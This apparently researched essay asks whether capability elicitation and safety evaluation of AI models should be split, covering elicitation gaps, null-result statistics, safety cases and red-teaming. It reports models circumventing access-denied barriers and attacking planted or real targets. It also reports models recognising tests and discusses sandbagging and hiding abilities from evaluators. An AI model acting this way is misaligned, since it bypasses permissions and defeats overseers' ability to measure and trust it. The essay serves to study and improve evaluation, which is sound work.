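# Should capability elicitation and safety evaluation be run by separate teams on separate schedules?

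## What the two jobs are and what it means to separate them

Companies that develop large AI models test them during training, before release and afterwards. Much of this testing measures how good a model is at useful work, such as writing software or answering medical questions. Safety evaluation is testing that helps a company decide whether the risks allow it to continue training the model, let its own staff use it, or release it to the public. Both jobs depend on capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, longer runs or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. A company can assign the two jobs to the same people or to different people, and can do them together or at different points in a model's development.

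The choice matters because many safety findings are negative. When a company reports that its model could not carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen, everyone else has to trust that the testers tried hard enough to make it do so.

### Why a first score is seldom the best

A language model's test score depends on how the tester words the task, which tools the model has, how long it may work and how many attempts count. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual elicitation techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, have it write several answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another. Many of these techniques need a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.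 The institute cites research in which elicitation raised performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

Test results also depend on how long a model is given to work. For its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves across levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with that model, gives a starker example. Security experts set Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. They gave it source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, but no ideas of their own. The first working attack took 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have had no working exploit to report. That attack was against a build that lacked some of the public version's protections, and adapting it to the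 official release took another 12 hours.

Refusals also pull scores down. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and scoring treats a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, and the company uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as its threshold for concern. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The model's real ability presumably lies between those figures, so it could be above or below the threshold.

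A less crude remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists such versions alongside tool access and small changes to a model's internals as ways to avoid underestimating ability. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for much of the biological testing of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, but the company's *System Card* (2026) notes that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. A helpful-only version can also score lower than the ordinary model. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the helpful-only version of OpenAI's Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI ran both and reported the higher figure.

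Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) built from known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects the model's memory of published flaws inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw the task was built on, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in.

Under-elicitation happens when testers lack the skill, time, tools or access to bring out an ability the model has. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the best performance testers could have obtained. Nobody knows that best figure, so OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound. A null result, in which the dangerous ability did not appear, may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers under-elicited it, or that the model was sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance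 on an evaluation. To check that a procedure can find an ability, testers can run it on a positive control, a model they already know has that ability.

### Performance tests and the three kinds of safety evaluation

Suppose a pharmacy hires a technician. A performance test measures how quickly and accurately the technician fills prescriptions. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the technician knows enough chemistry to make a poison. A propensity evaluation checks whether drugs go missing on the technician's shifts. In a safeguard test, someone presents a forged prescription to see whether the pharmacy's checks catch it.

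The two jobs are similar in AI. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a performance test for clinical uses, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers use scores like these to judge whether a change in training worked, and product staff use them to decide what to offer and to whom.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on troubleshooting virology experiments, using 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Astra scored 55.78%, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 virology experts.

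A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks, put a barrier in the way, such as an access-denied error, and recorded whether the model respected it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in 19%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the research agenda, explains that evaluators need both measurements because a capability creates the hazard and the propensity to use it affects how likely the harm is.

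In a safeguard test, testers check whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against misuse. They put their elicitation effort into improving the attacker. OpenAI had automated attackers converse with Astra over many turns and adjust their strategy as they went. When an attacker had *n* attempts, the defence counted as successful only if all *n* failed. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, the defence would survive 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

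Not all companies use these labels. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has sections on "abuse potential", "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities", which correspond roughly to safeguard, propensity and dangerous-capability testing.

The pharmacy example also makes the boundaries look firmer than they are. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, as a dangerous-capability test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. It then made some of the hardest challenges into a propensity test by planting a second target in the surrounding test system to see whether a frustrated model would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of these cases, and Astra attacked them in none. Cyber skill is dangerous but also has commercial uses, such as the code-scanning service that Anthropic sells, which runs on Mythos 5.1. A company that split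 performance testing from safety evaluation would have to decide which side owns the hacking benchmarks, even though both sides would need them.

### Capability thresholds

Dangerous-capability results inform decisions through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Seven of the twelve stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

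OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

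These definitions are in words and the tests produce numbers, so someone has to decide which scores meet a definition. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on individual tests, often based on expert performance or surveys of experts. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High biological capability, and the company treated the model as High as a precaution. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats its recent models as if they do. When a score falls below a threshold, a company can still keep a safety margin between the two to allow for elicitation gaps and later progress.

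### One model from training to release

Researchers save versions of a model throughout training, called checkpoints, and test their performance to steer the training. Safety testing can begin at the same stage. Microsoft AI (2026) built internal safety benchmarks to guide the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, and had red-teamers, testers who act as attackers, look for weaknesses throughout development.

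For Astra, the decisive dangerous-capability result came while the model was still in development. In early August 2026, internal tests and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, it reported further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI took these measures partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models had recently exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company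 that hosts AI models.

The next decision, whether staff could use the model, depended on propensity. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before making Astra more broadly available to employees as a coding agent. It also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for higher-severity misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol.

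All three kinds of safety evaluation inform the decision whether to release a model. The dangerous-capability results determine which safeguards the company's policy requires, the safeguard tests show whether those safeguards work, and the propensity results are evidence about what the model might do without a malicious user. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Testing continued after release, and on September 22 the company corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs.

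Anthropic takes a broadly similar approach, testing several checkpoints during training and then basing its final determination on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also has to choose which configuration to test, because it offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Testing Mythos gives a better measure of the model's underlying ability, and testing Fable better shows what the public will encounter. Anthropic kept the same two forms in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

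### What "separate" can mean

Separating the two jobs involves deciding who does the testing and when. The testers design the tests, build the scaffolds and try to get the best performance they can from the model. Their schedule determines which checkpoint they receive, at what point in development, and how long they have with it. Teams and schedules can each be shared or separate, so there are four possible arrangements.

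| | One timetable | Two timetables |
|---|---|---|
| **One team** | The same people test each checkpoint for performance and for danger. | The same people test performance continuously and return for safety evaluation at set points. |
| **Separate teams** | Two groups work on the same checkpoint over the same period and report separately. | A second group, inside or outside the company, tests on its own calendar and perhaps on a different checkpoint. |

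A separate schedule does not have to follow model releases. An Anthropic policy that METR quoted in 2025 required a comprehensive safety assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods, had increased fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Reporting can also have its own schedule. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a broader risk report at other times. Its August 2026 risk report covered its models as of July 15, some weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out.

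In practice companies mix these arrangements. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself and also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without harmlessness training.

A company can also assign capability elicitation and the verdict on safety to different people, even when a single team does all the testing. The table leaves out this split. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one version, in which one report covers a model's capabilities and another covers its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. An independent panel could also work from a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. So two people who both want "separate" safety evaluation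 may want different changes. One may want new testers, while the other may accept the current testers but want someone else to judge whether the system is safe.

Independence guards against testing shaped by what the tester wants to find. This includes developer sandbagging, in which a company tests weakly because it would rather not find a dangerous ability. But independent evaluators may run weaker tests if they work at a distance from the people who know the model.

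## What a negative test result proves when elicitation is weak or strong

A null result on a dangerous-capability test is one part of what safety researchers call an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines this as an argument that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. Testers can have the model attempt the action, or they can show that it lacks a skill the action requires. Both methods assume that the model performed as well as it could.

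### From a low score to "safe enough"

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a full inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the conclusion that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to the test results. A company that has just finished testing reasons from the results up to the conclusion, and it assumes something about elicitation at every step.

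Suppose a model solves only a few capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden string. If the company concludes that the model lacks the skill to solve the rest, it assumes that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities and that the model didn't deliberately underperform. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think a limited effort may be enough for an unskilled amateur, but for sophisticated attackers they want the best available prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Testers should keep revising these on practice tasks until they see no more avoidable failures and extra work brings little improvement.

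The company then infers that a model that fails the challenges could not help with a real attack. It decides what counts as failing by comparing the model's score with the scores of people at known skill levels, such as cybersecurity apprentices. It assumes that the testers' set-up was at least as good as anything a real attacker would build. A model that is little help to someone typing questions into a chat window might do much better as an agent with its own tools, so testers may need to try both. The challenges must also test skills that a real attack needs. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that failing the test proves little if there is another route to the same harm. Better elicitation on the same challenges would not fix that.

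Companies must also use a handful of attack scenarios to represent cyber risk in general. Under the template, they test the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But these scenarios are easiest by human standards, so the company is assuming that its testers would have noticed if the model were unusually good at something people find hard.

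Finally, the company applies a result from the day of the test to the months or years the model is in use. Elicitation methods improve in that time, so by relying on the result, the company assumes that nobody will find a method good enough to push the model over the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety margin that allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and for additional training with more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training run. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

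In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a model with bad goals could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and it cited tests in which Gemini fell short on both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of the argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, without anyone hiding anything, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

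The reviewers also asked whether the test results were more likely if each claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Both assessments used the same scores and differed because of later steps in the reasoning.

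### What safeguard and propensity claims depend on

Once a model can do the dangerous thing, an inability argument no longer works, and the developer has to claim that its safeguards will prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might support that claim. Its example attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 to spend. A red team tries to get the model to fulfil harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests each member gets the model to fulfil against the hours they spend. When the system would have banned a red-teamer's account, the developer lets them continue and adds the time that getting around the ban would have taken to their hours.

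These curves are useful only if the red team is a strong enough substitute for the attacker. Clymer and colleagues therefore require red-teamers who are more competent on average than the novices, have competitive resources, and have good reason to try hard. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind goes further and gives its red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team apart from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. This is a good reason to separate attackers from defenders, but not to separate the people who measure performance from the people who measure danger.

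Claims about what a model tends to do depend on realistic test conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models acting as research assistants inside an AI company and found no sabotage of safety research when they had chances to commit it. To check how realistic the test was, the researchers asked models to tell its transcripts apart from records of real use at the AI Security Institute. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models identified the test more easily in the sabotage scenarios. The researchers concede that a model might commit sabotage only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

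Even a propensity score of zero can have more than one cause. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

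GPT-5.5 never went through with the attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short, so this result may reflect a lack of ability more than restraint. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, went through with the attack in 7% and 32% of runs. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement was real. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fake.

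A propensity team that didn't know about GPT-5.5's hacking skill could easily have taken its result of zero as good news. So if a company splits the work, the propensity testers still need the capability results.

### How much one null result should change the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to put a number on a null result. It needs two probabilities. The first, q1, is the chance that a test procedure shows the dangerous ability when the model has it. The second, q0, is the chance that the same procedure appears to show the ability when the model does not have it. This can happen if, for example, the model remembers a published solution or a grader makes a mistake. After n independent null results,

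odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose that before testing there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that q0, the chance of a positive result if the model lacks the ability, is 0.1. If a skilled team with a q1 (the chance of a positive result if the model has the ability) of 0.9 finds nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and the probability that the model has the ability falls to 10%. If a weaker team with a q1 of 0.3 finds nothing, the multiplier is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and the probability falls only to about 44%. Both teams would report the same result, but the weaker team would need about nine independent null results to match the skilled team's one.

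The table gives the same calculation for other made-up values, again starting from 50%.

| Chance of finding the ability if present (q1) | Chance of a false alarm (q0) | Probability of danger after one null result | Independent null results needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 31% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 44% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 40% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | No number is enough |

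The last two rows show why Kaur objects to judging red teams by how often their attacks succeed. A procedure that flags nearly every model has a high q1, but a negative result from it provides little evidence because q0 is also high.

A negative result from a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Suppose a dangerous model produces a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If a model produces no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts, the odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by 0.77, so the benchmark provides about as much evidence as one null result from the weaker team. Kaur calculates that matching a single campaign by the skilled team would take roughly 4,400 such prompts.

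If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to L. If L is 100 and the starting odds are even, the null results have to reduce the odds a hundredfold. That would take the skilled team three independent campaigns and the weaker team 19.

The probability of danger after a null result also depends on the probability before the test. As models approach a threshold, a company has more reason to expect the next one to cross it. If the probability of danger starts at 80%, a null result from the skilled team lowers it to 31%, while one from the weaker team lowers it only to 76%.

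### Why a second null result may add little

The n in the formula is the number of independent trials, which is easy to overcount. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one trial. According to Kaur, running another means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Benchmark prompts also overlap, because their writers often produce them from templates. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, the benchmark provides about as much information as one with 29% as many prompts, all independent.

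A second team's null result adds less evidence when both teams would miss the ability for the same reason. The skilled team misses the ability 10% of the time. If all its misses were due to chance, a null result from a second, equally skilled team would lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%. But if the first team misses the ability whenever the model needs a particular tool, and the second team inherits its prompts and scaffold, the second team will lack the tool too and miss the same cases. The probability then stays at about 10%. If half the misses come from a shared gap like this and half from chance, the second null result lowers the probability to about 6%.

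Having the second team start from scratch makes its result more independent, but it may also make the team worse at elicitation. An independent team with a q1 of 0.3 would lower the probability from 10% only to 8%, a smaller reduction than the skilled team achieved while sharing half of its blind spots with the first team. A second team adds the most when it is good at elicitation and uses different methods, and making it a separate team doesn't guarantee either.

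DeepMind's argument about Gemini holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness, so each claim seems to serve as a backup for the other. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks that argument, lists as an open problem that both claims rest on the same testing method. If that method under-elicits the model, both claims could be wrong.

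### Measuring the testers

A team can't work out q1, its chance of finding an ability that is present, from the model it is testing, however many null results it collects. It needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability. If it finds the ability in three of ten fresh campaigns on the control, its q1 is about 0.3. Kaur observes that AI companies routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeed on them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a null result should lower the probability of danger to 10% or to 44%.

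Ten campaigns give only a rough estimate of q1. If the team succeeds in nine of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to almost 1. If q1 is 0.55, one null result would lower the probability of danger from 50% to 33%, compared with 10% if q1 is 0.9.

The control must also resemble the model under test. If the new model behaves differently when it identifies a test in its reasoning, and the control does not, the team will overestimate q1. The false-alarm rate, q0, is even harder to measure because it requires a model that certainly lacks the ability. Kaur advises using a high estimate of q0 when in doubt, because this makes the null result weaker evidence.

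### Whether any test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object to inability arguments altogether. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that tests can set only a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best, and someone may later find a better scaffold or training method. A model that lacks one part of a dangerous skill might also learn that part from material it reads during the task.

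Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical version of the objection that focuses on the evaluator. For example, a wine taster who can tell fifty wines apart can answer as if there were ten, and an examiner who can tell only ten apart will never know. But a taster who can tell only five apart can't hide that from a thorough examiner. So a test can expose a model that perceives less than its evaluator, but it can't rule out that the model perceives more.

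According to Mahran, stronger elicitation does not expose a model that hides an ability by answering exactly as a weaker model would. A more discerning evaluator can catch an imperfect imitation, as can a group of evaluators who each notice different things, but an extra evaluator helps only if they can detect a difference that the others can't. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated. The proof shows that a model could hide an ability this way, but not how likely this is.

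The usual reply is that most decisions don't require knowing the model's limit. A company that worries about misuse needs a narrower claim, for example that amateurs with public tools, a few weeks and a few thousand dollars can't get a working attack out of this model. Testers can check that by trying harder than the amateurs could. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. The testers might use a helpful-only version of the model or fine-tune it for the dangerous task, options the public doesn't have. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model. It may also be too small against a government with its own experts.

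Kaur makes the same distinction. When harm is rare, a null result provides almost no evidence about whether a model is incapable under every possible method of elicitation, but it can provide a good deal of evidence about what a stated procedure would bring out.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes "human-bounding" elicitation, which sets a limit on what people could get out of a model. A red team stands in for those people, and the limit holds if the red team is at least as capable as they are. In the paper's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, so the terrorists would probably fail to extract anything the contractors couldn't. But the contractors would be far less capable than the whole world's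 AI researchers improving an openly published model for years. Redwood Research therefore ties the limit to a fixed deployment and wants developers to repeat the tests as methods improve.

"Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do later, if real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. There is no human attacker to use as a standard, so the developer has to build a version of the model that performs at least as dangerously as the original might, either by prompting a helpful-only version or by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. The developer then has to argue that the method removed whatever was holding the model back.

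Training a model to show an ability can fail even if the model is hiding nothing. There may be too few examples to train on, or the examples may come from people when the model would do better with a strategy no person would use. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify a claim of full elicitation for a model acting on its own. Redwood Research treats whether elicitation is complete as a practical question that developers can study by planting an ability in a model, training the model to conceal it, and seeing whether their methods recover it.

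Setting the two limits requires different staff. Outside specialists who know how attackers work can set the limit on people, provided they get enough access. The developer's own capability researchers are the most likely to be able to set the limit on the model, because that requires fine-tuning it and knowing in detail how the developer trained it.

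## How much capability weak testing misses

In an early attempt to measure how much elicitation adds, METR (2024) built agents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and answering science questions. With the same basic scaffold, the pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time and a later release succeeded 30% of the time. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Post-training added about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

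METR's staff then tried to improve the released model from outside. They rewrote the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. They tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model well for this kind of work, it is hard to improve it much further. But they had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably inflates the first gain. They also had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's public service, which may have limited the second gain.

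Under the elicitation guidelines that METR published alongside the study, a score should reflect what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own protocol as a checklist for all its teams. Its testers set a baseline, run a pilot study, and report techniques that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them. They look for gross failures and fix them, and they work through the known prompting techniques before accepting a score. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and admits that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Experience with a particular model is therefore valuable, and a newly formed separate team would start without it.

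Good elicitation costs little compared with training. The estimate the institute cites, of gains worth five to twenty times more training compute, comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The paper puts the cost of some of these enhancements at less than 1% of the cost of training.

Under-elicitation has six main sources, and the people who can fix them often work in different parts of a company.

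| Source | What it changes | Who can usually fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | How well the model understands the task and plans its work | Experts in the subject, and people who have worked with the model for a long time |
| Scaffold and tools | What the model can do, look up, remember and check | Engineers who build agents, often for the company's products |
| Number of attempts | Whether one bad run counts as a failure | Whoever sets the scoring rules and pays for the runs |
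| Computing budget per task | How far the model gets before the test stops it | Whoever controls the money and the deadline |
| Refusals | Whether the score reflects ability or willingness | The developer's training staff, or anyone skilled enough if the weights are public |
| Lack of fine-tuning | Whether the model has practised this kind of task | The developer's training staff, who have the data and the software |

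### Computing budget and number of attempts

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that a model may read and write on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the effect of raising this cap. The institute expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest recent models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

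An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with more.

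Low token caps also make progress look slower. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third. A company that used scores from tests with low caps to predict when its models would cross a capability threshold would predict too late a date.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, each using its own private hacking challenges. In both sets of tests, each doubling of the token budget raised models' success rate by a roughly constant number of points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Suppose, as in an example AISI gives, that a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million.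 That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

Testers can raise a token cap without special access, but they need money and time. The institute's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which is trivial for a large AI company. Time may be harder to find, because testers have to read the transcripts, fix what went wrong and run the tests again.

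AISI still uses the low cap for some purposes. In May 2026, it explained that without the 2.5-million limit, models succeed so often on its shorter tasks that it can't calculate time horizons. The cap and a simple scaffold let it compare models with one another, although they understate what the models can do. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a company deciding whether a model is safe needs the larger budget. The same staff could run both tests, as long as nobody used the tracking score as the safety result.

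Larger inference budgets improve performance in hacking more than in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. All runs used the same scaffold, and models could replace the early part of a long run with their own summary to keep working. They could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

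| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
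| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Still, the differences between benchmarks are large. Raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual amount barely changed the HealthBench score, while a second or third try helped considerably.

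McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. That rule is generous when the model can't tell which answer is right, and when they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. The generous rule is often realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic for laboratory advice, because someone following faulty advice may not find out for weeks.

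### When two teams test the same model

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs, and companies often quote their scores on it when they release a model. OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1, but Epoch AI got 68% when it ran the same model, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The post attributes the gap to the scaffold.

That explanation is plausible. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI experiment in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The 8-point gap for GPT-5.1 fits within that range. But Epoch AI had also removed some unreliable tasks and adjusted its prompts, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gap. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* adds another possible cause. Several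 companies may offer the same model, and for some models testers get different scores depending on which company runs it.

The developer's own scaffold isn't always better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers and have worked on extensively. Neither product did better in these tests, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. An experienced outside team can evidently match a developer's public tools. A less careful team can badly underestimate a model's capability. In the 2024 study, two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent on the same model. Since a scaffold comes with its own prompts, comparisons like these seldom show how much of a difference is due to prompts alone.

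Hacking tests have a similar history. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, describes a pattern in which one study reports that a model performs poorly and a later team gets much better results from it. The later team may know the model better, try harder or be lucky. Palisade proposes that many teams compete for the highest score, and it organised two hacking competitions to try this. Separate teams can improve elicitation in this setup because each has a reason to find what the others missed, whereas handing the whole job to a single separate team could leave the same gap in place.

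### Refusals and fine-tuning

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill can train away its refusals or teach it dangerous skills. OpenAI's researchers tried to do both to gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build such a model from scratch.

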